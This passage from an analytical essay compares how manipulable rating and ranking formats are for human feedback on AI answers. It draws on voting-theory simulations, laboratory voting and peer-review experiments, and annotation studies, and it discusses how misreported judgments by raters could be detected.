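| Rankings: Kemeny–Young | 2.9% | 0.30% | 11.3% | 1.34% |
| Rankings: instant runoff | 3.2% | 0.49% | 13.6% | 2.74% |
| Rankings: plurality | 5.1% | 0.74% | 18.4% | 3.11% |
| Rankings: majority Borda | 5.9% | 0.80% | 15.4% | 1.44% |
| Rankings: Borda | 7.8% | 0.85% | 25.4% | 2.80% |
| Ratings: majority judgment | 12.2% | 1.13% | 17.9% | 1.68% |
| Ratings: linear median | 12.8% | 1.30% | 18.8% | 1.94% |
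| Ratings: range voting | 21.0% | 2.31% | 30.6% | 3.46% |

With three options, the best rating rule is more manipulable than the worst ranking rule. With six, Jennings calls the best rating rules almost as good as the best ranking rules. That is reasonable for 1,000 voters, where majority judgment is at 1.68% and Kemeny–Young at 1.34%. It overstates the similarity for ten voters, where the figures are 17.9% and 11.3%. Annotation panels are much closer to that size.

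The table also separates the effect of the format from the effect of the rule, because Borda and range voting both add up points, while majority Borda and majority judgment both use medians. With six options and ten voters, moving from a sum to a median cuts the share by about 40% in either format, while moving from ratings to rankings under the same kind of rule cuts it by only about 15%. The format has a larger effect with three options, where ratings are two to three times as manipulable as rankings under the same kind of rule, so the view that the rule matters more than the format holds better for long lists than for short ones.

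Most of the figures fall about tenfold when the number of voters rises a hundredfold. A single ballot decides the winner less often because the typical gap between random totals grows with the square root of the number of voters.

### Coalitions and survey data

Jennings lets one voter lie while everybody else stays honest. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, consider groups of voters. They call an election resistant if no group that prefers another option to the one that wins under honest voting could elect that option by changing its ballots. They tested 54 rules with three candidates, mainly on data from the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians from −5 to 5. They formed 126,637 elections by taking every set of three politicians from 610 surveys.

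Their second measure is how often honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total rating.

| Rule | Elections that no group can manipulate | Honest voting elects the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 100% | 51.8% |
| Instant runoff | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Kemeny–Young | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 77.5% | 90.3% |
| Approval | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Range voting, ratings rescaled | 70.3% | 95.5% |
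| Borda | 62.3% | 95.4% |
| Range voting | 18.1% | 100% |

Range voting is again the most manipulable, but the other methods fall in a different order than in Jennings's results. Instant runoff resists manipulation by groups far better than Kemeny–Young does, although a single voter could manipulate it slightly more often. Under Kemeny–Young, a group can bury a rival together, while instant runoff gives voters no reason to bury.

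The two range voting rows differ only in that the rescaled version uses software to stretch each voter's ratings, so that the favourite gets 1 and the least liked option gets 0. Ratings of 5, 3 and 2 become 1, 1/3 and 0. Rescaling raises the share of resistant elections from 18.1% to 70.3%, ahead of a Borda count. Most of the weakness of summed ratings in this data therefore comes from honest voters using only part of the scale, which lets strategic voters gain by using the rest. The same effect probably inflates Jennings's figures for range voting, because his honest voters don't stretch their scores either.

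A drawback of rescaling for AI feedback is that a rater can no longer say that all three answers are poor. A rater who sees hardly any difference between them also counts as much as one who sees a large difference.

A designer can also keep the ratings and change how the winner is chosen. The new rule compares options in pairs, using the order of each voter's ratings, and elects the option that beats every other by a majority. If there is no such option, it elects the one with the highest total. This change raised the share of resistant elections from 18.1% to 70.8% for range voting and from 62.3% to 76.9% for the Borda count. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the change can never make a resistant election manipulable, provided that under the original rule a majority that knows the other votes can always elect any option it likes.

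Other comparisons find the same rules most and least vulnerable to strategic voting. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) simulated eight rules with three sources of data and found instant runoff the least vulnerable. The most vulnerable group included Borda, which uses rankings, and approval and range voting, which use ratings. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) treats instant runoff's resistance as established and tries to explain it.

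Under instant runoff, an option can lose because voters ranked it higher, which is a problem for anyone collecting feedback on answers. Jennings gives an example with 21 voters, of whom 8 rank the options A, B, C, 2 rank them B, A, C, 5 rank them B, C, A, and 6 rank them C, A, B. C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A beats B by 14 to 7. If the two B, A, C voters come to prefer A and move it to first place, B drops out instead and C beats A by 11 to 10. Instant runoff also doesn't produce a usable score for each answer, which a reward model needs.

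### What random opinions leave out

Jennings assumed that every ranking was equally likely, which voting theorists call the impartial culture. He defends this assumption by saying that "if it is not realistic, at least it is not contrived." Green-Armytage and colleagues included this model among their six sources of data. Its resistance scores had correlations of only about 0.6 with those from the two surveys and the two most similar mathematical models. With many voters, the model gives all options nearly the same number of first places, which is rare in real elections. With 99 voters, many rules were manipulable in almost every election, but with nine voters the results were closer to those from the other sources.

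Laslier (2010), in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, argues that different ways of simulating opinions suit different tasks, and uses a separate family of models for judging projects in which everyone has a common interest. Rating answers on politics or tone looks more like an election, but rating them for accuracy looks more like judging such projects, because raters are trying to assess the same quality and differ mostly by mistake.

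Durand's model starts from the impartial culture and gives one ranking extra weight. Each of the three rules he studied (plurality, a two-round system and instant runoff) has a critical amount of extra weight. As the electorate grows, the probability that some group can manipulate the result approaches 1 below that amount and 0 above it. Broad agreement among raters about a set of answers may therefore protect a rule that is highly vulnerable to manipulation when they are divided.

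An impartial culture also contains no fillers, because no option is one that every rater considers weak. Suppose that each of ten raters is equally likely to prefer A or B, gives their favourite 6 and the other 5 on the 1 to 7 scale, and puts the fillers last. Ties go to A. The chance that a randomly chosen rater could gain by misreporting is then as follows.

| Combining rule | Chance that the rater could gain |
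|---|---|
| Mean rating | 35.7% |
| Borda count, three fillers | 28.7% |
| Borda count, one filler | 12.3% |
| Median rating (lower middle score) | 0% |
| Kemeny–Young | 0% |

Under the mean, a rater can reverse the result even when their side is outnumbered seven to three. Under a Borda count with one filler, they can do so only when the raters split evenly. No rater can gain under the median or Kemeny–Young in this example, although in Jennings's electorates of the same size the corresponding figures were 12.2% and 2.9%. The example favours the median because the raters' opinions of A and B are exactly opposed, and it disadvantages the mean because every rater has only a slight preference. A designer assessing the risk in a particular project would learn more from simulations using that project's past judgments than from either table.

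### Comparing rules case by case

Comparing two rules on every possible set of opinions avoids the need to choose a model of opinions. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, do this with a definition from research on school admissions. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if some voter can gain under the first whenever some voter can gain under the second.

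They apply it to two families of rules that use rankings. In the first, called $k$-approval, each voter's top $k$ options get one point each. In the second, a truncated Borda count, the top option gets $k$ points, the next $k-1$, and so on down to zero. Plurality is the case $k=1$ of both families.

No two members of the $k$-approval family can be put in order, whatever the number of voters and options. Two small cases with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking show why:

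- All three voters rank the options B, A, C. Under plurality B wins and everyone is content. Under 2-approval A and B tie on three points and A wins the tie, so any voter can elect B by moving A to last place.
- One voter ranks them B, C, A, one A, B, C, and one C, B, A. Under plurality all three tie and A wins, so the last voter does better by voting for B. Under 2-approval B wins with three points and nobody can gain.

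Truncated Borda counts can't be ordered by manipulability either, except when there are only two voters. In that case, giving points to one more place makes the rule more manipulable, except that the full Borda count can't be compared with the rest. The paper compares rules only within each family, and its version of approval makes every voter approve exactly $k$ options, so it offers little evidence about rating forms. Still, its results suggest that no ranking of formats by manipulability is likely to hold for all possible opinions.

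### What an uninformed rater should do

The simulated manipulators know how everyone else voted, but a real rater usually has to guess. Jennings therefore also measured how often a voter would gain by replacing the honest ballot with a random one. With three options and ten voters, the rate was 1.6% for a Borda count, down from 7.8% with full knowledge, and 1.0% for Kemeny–Young, down from 2.9%. With six options, the Borda rate fell from 25.4% to 2.9%. Jennings concludes that a Borda count is much safer when voters don't know which options are popular.

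With three options, range voting's figure fell from 21.0% to 2.2%, but this drop does not show that range voting depends on information even more. A random scorecard rarely looks like an exaggerated one, and a strategic rater who knows nothing about the other votes would exaggerate rather than score at random.

Under the earlier calculation for a large group, when ratings on a 0 to 10 scale are summed, a rater who values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 changes their expected result by $6p_{BC}-4p_{AB}$ with each point they give B. Each $p$ is the chance, per point, that one ballot decides between that pair. A rater with no idea which race is close treats the chances as equal, so the change is positive and they gain by giving B 10 instead of an honest 6, even without knowing anything about the other votes. An uninformed rater does best by giving the maximum to every answer they value above their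 own average and the minimum to the rest. Green-Armytage and colleagues use the same cut-off to define an honest approval vote, so an honest approval vote matches what an uninformed strategic rater would do with ratings.

Under a Borda count, the rater can bury B by swapping it with C. This increases A's lead over B by one point, reduces B's lead over C by two, and reduces A's lead over C by one. The expected change is

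$$4\,p_{AB} - 12\,p_{BC} - 10\,p_{AC}.$$

If the three near-ties are equally likely, this is negative, and the other false rankings also do worse than the honest one. If C is equally likely to be level with A or with B, burying helps the rater only when a near-tie between A and B is at least 5.5 times as likely as either of the others. A false vote for C in a single B–C comparison shifts pooled win counts in the same way, so the same condition applies to comparisons.

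For AI answers, though, this protection can be weak. If C is a visibly bad answer, $p_{BC}$ and $p_{AC}$ are close to zero, and a rater can tell this by reading C, without knowing how other people voted. The need for information protects a ranking only when at least three answers could plausibly win.

A fully informed rater also has to use more of that information under a ranking than under ratings. To choose the best false scorecard, the rater needs to know only who would win. For rules that give points by position, Teplova and Ianovski prove that a rater who can gain at all can do so with one particular ranking. It lists the options the rater prefers to the honest winner first, ordered from the highest total on the other ballots to the lowest. The honest winner and everything worse follow, ordered from the lowest total to the highest. In the ten-rater example with three fillers, if everyone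 ranks the fillers C, D, E, an A supporter should submit A, E, D, C, B. Any order of the fillers would have worked, but with several strong rivals the rater would need the other raters' totals for all of them.

### Students told to manipulate their rankings

To gain by lying, reviewers who rank their competitors need to know where their own work stands, while reviewers who score them do not. Stelmakh and colleagues tested how quickly people learn to use that knowledge. They had 55 students from a graduate course on AI play a game with 20 positions, each with a different value from 1 to 20 that stood for the quality of the player's work. Players saw their own value and those of four others, ranked the four, and tried to improve their place in a Borda count. The researchers instructed them to manipulate.

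In the first four rounds, the players faced programs that always ranked honestly, and after each round the players learned whether their strategy had helped. They received a hint after the second round. In the fifth round, the players competed against each other.

In the first round, players most often reversed the honest order, which on average gains nothing. Over the next rounds, most switched to a better strategy, ranking the works furthest in value from their own first and the closest last. A player whose work has value 10 and who sees works with values 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12. Against honest opponents, this strategy helps regardless of where the player's own work ranks.

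| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who reversed the honest order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Players who put the closest rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Detection rate with impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detection rate without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The shares exclude the 4 to 18 players per round whose strategy the researchers could not classify. In the fifth round, another 16% used a strategy designed to beat players who put their closest rivals last.

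The game can't show whether difficulty deters people, because everyone was told to manipulate. In the game, the need for information made the first misreports less effective but no less frequent, and feedback removed most of this difficulty within three rounds. A leaderboard that publishes its scores gives raters similar but much less clear feedback, because thousands of other votes affect the same scores.

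Misreports that don't help the rater still distort the scores. In the example with values 16, 12, 7 and 2, an honest ranking gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Reversing it does nothing for the rater but moves the four works by 8 points in total, compared with 6 for putting the closest rivals last. A designer who wants accurate scores gains little when raters lie badly, but a great deal when raters stay honest because they expect no benefit from lying. The Borda count calculation suggests that a careful rater without information would stay honest, but half of the students whose strategies could be classified chose a useless lie in the first round.

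### Detecting misreported rankings

A rater who gives every rival the lowest score leaves a pattern in the scores, and researchers have caught manipulation by comparing suspected reviewers' scores with those of honest reviewers. Reviewers can hide the pattern by raising the scores of weak rivals while lowering those of strong ones. A ranking leaves no such pattern, because every reviewer uses each place exactly once.

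Stelmakh and colleagues therefore look at whom each ranking helps. Let $\pi_i$ be the ranking that reviewer $i$ submitted, and let $\text{place}_i(\pi)$ be the final place of that reviewer's own work if they submit $\pi$ and nobody else changes anything. With one work per reviewer, the test computes

$$\tau = \sum_i \Big(\text{place}_i(\pi_i) - \text{average of } \text{place}_i(\pi) \text{ over all possible rankings } \pi\Big).$$

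First place is numbered 1, so a strongly negative $\tau$ means that reviewers' rankings helped their own work more than random rankings would have. The test randomly reassigns the works to different authors many times, never giving reviewers a work they had judged, and recalculates $\tau$ each time. It flags the rankings as suspicious if the real $\tau$ is lower than about 95% of the recalculated values.

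The test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under any combining rule, if the works go to reviewers at random and an honest reviewer's errors don't depend on their own work. The second condition may fail in classrooms, where stronger students also grade more accurately, but the false alarm rate stayed within 5% in simulations of that case.

The detection rates in the table come from 1,000 random selections of 20 players for each round. The test works well when it can replace the other reviewers' rankings with impartial ones, such as an instructor's. Without impartial rankings, it detected almost no manipulation in the fourth round, although nearly everybody was manipulating successfully against honest programs. The test then checked whether each player's ranking helped that player given the other players' rankings, which were also manipulated, and by that standard it didn't. In the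 fifth round, even impartial rankings didn't improve detection, which the paper attributes to an unlucky assignment of works. Simulations with the same mix of strategies and many different assignments detected manipulation much more often.

A test for successful manipulation misses players who reversed their rankings for no benefit, though their reports were just as false. It also detects manipulation only in the group as a whole, so it can't show which players lied.

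Running the test requires knowing which work each reviewer wants to win. An annotation company could record which of its raters work for a developer whose model is under review, and the operator of a contest judged by AI models knows who built each judge. A public leaderboard has no such record of its anonymous visitors, so it can't run this test on their votes.

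## How real raters behave under each format

The students in the peer-review game manipulated their rankings because Stelmakh and colleagues told them to. Laboratory elections with cash prizes show how often people manipulate their votes without being told to.

### Borda elections with cash prizes

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people in Bonn, nearly all undergraduates, into committees of three. Each committee chose one of four options by a Borda count, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. Each option paid each member a fixed amount, so the researchers knew everyone's honest ranking. In one version, the payments were as follows, in tokens worth €0.30.

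| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Second member | 14 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Third member | 14 | 16 | 19 | 0 |
| Points if everyone is honest | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

If everyone ranks honestly, b wins. The first member prefers a and can make it win by ranking b last, below the filler d. Then a gets 9 points, b and c get 8 each, and the first member earns five more tokens, or €1.50.

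Only the first member had information about the others. In half of the sessions, the first member saw the others' payments and voted at the same time as they did. In the other half, the first member also saw the others' votes before voting.

When informed members knew only the payments, 11% of them in one version and 17% in the other submitted a ranking that would have won them a better option against honest opponents. When they also knew the votes, the rates rose to 50% and 52% of the cases in which a gain was possible. Even with no risk, they passed up the extra money in about half of these cases.

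Only 31% of informed members reported their true ranking. Among those who knew only the payments, 47% put their second choice, b, first. If the other members are honest, this vote raises b's lead from one point to three. It also protects the voter from ending up with c or d if somebody votes unpredictably. One participant explained that b already had many points and that they wanted to avoid their third or fourth choice. A false report like this doesn't change the winner, so a count of successful manipulations would miss it. But a reward model learns from margins as well as order, so such votes would make it overestimate how much better the leading answer is.

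Members without information also misreported. About 75% of their first-round votes were honest, after Kube and Puppe excluded votes that participants described as random. In a follow-up with 96 new participants, nobody had any information about the others, and 81% of the first members and 73% of the second and third members ranked honestly. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who have made the effort to come to an experiment find it hard to just rank honestly, because it feels like doing nothing. Paid annotators may feel the same, in which case some will misreport even when nobody can gain from it.

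Kube and Puppe treat the 50% rate as an upper bound for real elections, which are more complicated. That bound seems too low for raters who judge repeatedly and see results. The Bonn participants voted three times and learned the outcomes only at the end, whereas players in Stelmakh and colleagues' game got feedback after each round and quickly learned to manipulate well.

### Experiments that change the ballot or the stakes

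Kube and Puppe used only one format. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in laboratory elections, and strategic behaviour differed significantly between them. Honest votes and votes that best served the voter were both most common under plurality and least common under the Borda count.

So people misreport more when they rank, but they do it less skilfully. This fits the Bonn results, where most false rankings were not attempts to get a better winner, and the earlier calculation that a false ranking is harder to plan than a false rating. Clumsy misreporting is fairly harmless if the designer only cares who wins, but it may be worse than a few skilful lies if the designer wants accurate scores.

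Bassi's experiment can't isolate the effect of the format, because each ballot came with its own counting rule. *The problem of the divided majority* (Granić, 2016) has the same limitation. It compared the same three systems, with and without information about other voters' preferences.

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) varied the competitive incentives for people who made creative works and reviewed each other's. The laboratory experiment had 144 participants, according to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article one of the researchers wrote for The Conversation. Competition made the works more innovative and diverse, but made reviews less fair and lowered agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that competitors marked down rivals to improve their own chances, and that competition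 led to more rejections without improving the art on display.

Here people manipulated their reviews without being asked to, as reviewers do in the theory of peer assessment. The result applies most directly to raters whose own work competes with what they judge, such as a developer's employees voting on a rival's model. It does not show whether a different format would have made the reviewers fairer.

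### French voters on short and long scales

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, kept the counting rule fixed and changed only the grading scale. During the first round of the 2017 French presidential election, they invited voters at four polling stations to fill in an unofficial ballot after casting the real one. Voters graded all eleven candidates, and the candidate with the highest total won. Each voter got a randomly chosen scale, so groups using different scales at the same station should have held similar opinions. A little over half of the voters took part.

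In Hérouville, near Caen, 350 people used a scale from 0 to 3 and 311 used one from 0 to 5.

| | Scale from 0 to 3 | Scale from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who gave only the top and bottom grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| The same, counting only the five major candidates | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Voters who used both ends of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

Most of these voters gave middle grades, and more so on the longer scale, whereas strategic voters would have given only the top and bottom grades. Baujard and colleagues conclude that most people were expressing their opinions, not trying to influence the result. Many didn't think even their favourite deserved a 5.

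The few strategic voters gain power when other voters don't use the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, someone whose grades run only from 0 to 3 has 60% of the influence of someone who uses all of it. A designer can even out raters' influence by stretching each rater's scores to fill the scale, as in the simulations by Green-Armytage and colleagues, or by using a scale with fewer steps.

Honest grades also depended on the labels. In Strasbourg, some voters used 0, 1 and 2 while others used −1, 0 and 1. A blank counted as the lowest grade on both scales, so the averages should have differed by exactly one point. After correcting for that difference, all six minor candidates did significantly better on the scale with a negative grade. Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, averaged 0.37 on that scale and 0.14 on the other. Marine Le Pen, whom most voters knew well and many rejected, averaged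 0.18 and 0.15. Voters seem unwilling to punish a candidate they know little about. A scale for AI answers that starts at −1 might favour answers that raters don't understand well enough to condemn, even if every rater is honest.

These ballots did not affect any outcome, so they provide limited evidence about strategy. Baujard and colleagues expect voters to be more strategic if a country adopted such a rule, because parties and the media would explain how to use it.

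None of these experiments gives people a fixed stake under a fixed counting rule and changes only the format. Baujard and colleagues come closest, but they compare rating scales with each other and their voters had no stake. In a simple, clean test, raters could judge three answers and earn a bonus if a particular one wins on total points. Half of them could give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points as they liked, while the other half would have to use each number once, and so would be ranking the answers. The researchers could collect honest opinions beforehand, without a bonus, and then compare how often and how far each group departed from them. The difference would measure the effect of the format alone.

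### How much honest annotators disagree

People who rate AI answers disagree a great deal even when they have nothing to gain. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at $18 an hour. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen chose between two answers or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their judgments. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences and compared these with the direct choices.

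| Ratings compared with direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both preferred the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both called the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One preferred an answer, the other called them equal | 45.0% |
| They preferred opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (Bansal and colleagues give 58% in their introduction, but their results table shows 40.6% agreement.) Most disagreements involved a tie in one format, which is less serious than a reversal. Still, among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed about a third of the time. Two unrelated sets of judgments with the same proportions of ties and wins would have agreed on about 33% of pairs, not far below the actual 41%.

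Different workers used each format, and people disagree even when they use the same one, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the format changes what people report. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side reported a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the comparison between formats the same way gives about 63%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a panel of three should be more stable than one person, but they suggest that much of the gap between formats comes from differences between people.

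Another result supports this. Bansal and colleagues also had raters score both answers side by side, and turned the scores into preferences. These differed from the preferences derived from scoring each answer separately in 58% of 500 comparisons, although both used a scale of 1 to 7. In the Nvidia data, where the same annotators gave both ratings and pairwise comparisons, the two agreed closely. Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying judgments, which would raise the agreement, but people probably also try to be consistent with the scores they have just given.

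Honest raters can still give different opinions under different formats. For one pair of answers, workers who compared them preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite older experiments in which people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher number. They argue that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever seems relevant at that moment. A side-by-side comparison makes differences between the answers stand out, while a rating makes people think about a standard.

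These honest differences can decide which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the chatbot. They then measured how often people preferred these picks to answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained model raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the unaided chatbot, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who may choose the evaluation format could therefore gain an advantage even if every rater is honest.

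### Why false reports are hard to spot

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased in one direction, so it didn't cancel out.

If removing a group of raters suspected of manipulation changes the results, that is little proof of manipulation. In the harm labels, removing raters who may simply have had no firm opinion changed almost a fifth of the verdicts.

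Filtering out inconsistent raters could help a strategic one. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers, because real preferences should stay the same across these changes. But a rater who plans to vote for one company's model should also answer consistently. If one of ten raters is strategic and the filter removes three honest but inconsistent raters, the strategic rater's share of the votes rises from 10% to 14%.

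Another way to find false reports is to look for raters who often disagree with the majority. Suppose an honest rater agrees with the majority on a share $p$ of pairs, and a strategic one flips a share $f$ of their own honest votes. On the flipped pairs, their agreement drops from $p$ to $1-p$, so their overall agreement falls by $f(2p-1)$. After $n$ votes, the standard error of the agreement rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The fall reaches two standard errors when

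$$n = \frac{4\,p(1-p)}{f^2\,(2p-1)^2}.$$

| Honest agreement with the majority | Votes needed if the rater flips 10% | Votes needed if the rater flips 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | about 1,400 | about 220 |
| 80% | about 180 | 28 |
| 95% | 24 | 4 |

If honest raters agree with the majority 63% of the time, about the agreement that Bansal and colleagues found, a rater can flip one vote in ten for 1,400 votes before their agreement rate falls two standard errors below the honest rate. Even then, a designer who flags everyone below that threshold would catch such a rater only about half the time, and would also flag about one honest rater in forty. The calculation assumes that all honest raters are equally likely to agree with the majority. Because real people differ, the designer would need still more votes and would tend to flag people with sincere minority views.

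By the same formula, a careful rater would lie on pairs where honest people split almost evenly, because the number of votes needed grows without limit as $p$ approaches one half. In Wu's experiments, flipped labels on these close pairs did the most damage to a reward model, so the most harmful lies are also the hardest to detect.

Manipulation is much easier to detect when the designer knows what a rater wants. If a rater is known to work for A's developer, the designer can check only the votes involving A. If the rater lies on all of those, about 14 votes would be enough to detect it at 63% agreement. But a rater who sincerely prefers A's style would produce the same voting pattern.

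Small exaggerations are just as hard to detect in ratings. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, one worker's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by an average of 1.08 points. In the earlier example with ten raters, if two of A's supporters report 7 for A and 4 for B instead of their honest 6 and 5, A wins by 5.6 to 5.4, and each false score is only one point from the honest one. The 7s would not look odd, because the workers gave many answers a perfect score. Marking a good answer down to 1 would stand out more, since about 80% of answers scored above 4.

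Cleaning the data doesn't remove these reports. In the Nvidia project, agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect, once Wang and colleagues filtered out the outliers. A rater who stays near the others passes this filter and can still change the data. If two annotators find B slightly better and a third claims A is slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out of the training set. That happened to 22% of the pairs, so a few more would attract no attention.

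### What is known about paid annotators

The evidence that people misreport for gain comes from students, laboratory participants and competing reviewers, all of whom could benefit from a particular result. The workers in the study by Bansal and colleagues earned an hourly wage, and neither that study nor the one by Wang and colleagues rewarded annotators for making a certain answer win. Ghafouri and colleagues provide newer evidence, but it concerns people who may lack a stable opinion rather than hide one.

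So the Bonn rates of 11% to 52% can't serve as estimates for annotation work. They might be too high for an annotator who doesn't care which answer wins, and too low for one who has a professional or political stake in the result and judges thousands of answers. A company could measure the rate among its own annotators by offering some of them a small bonus when a named model wins, and comparing their reports with those of colleagues who judge the same pairs without a bonus.

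Paid annotators may also misreport to look reliable. If they believe that a company drops outliers or judges workers by how often they agree, they do best to report what they expect others to say. The participants in Bonn who put the likely winner first did something similar, though for a different reason. On a rating scale, the safe answer is a common score such as 5 or 6. Wang and colleagues left the "equally good" option out of their comparisons partly so that annotators would look more closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Without that option, an annotator who wants to avoid standing out must guess which answer the others will prefer, and may find it just as easy to read both and decide.
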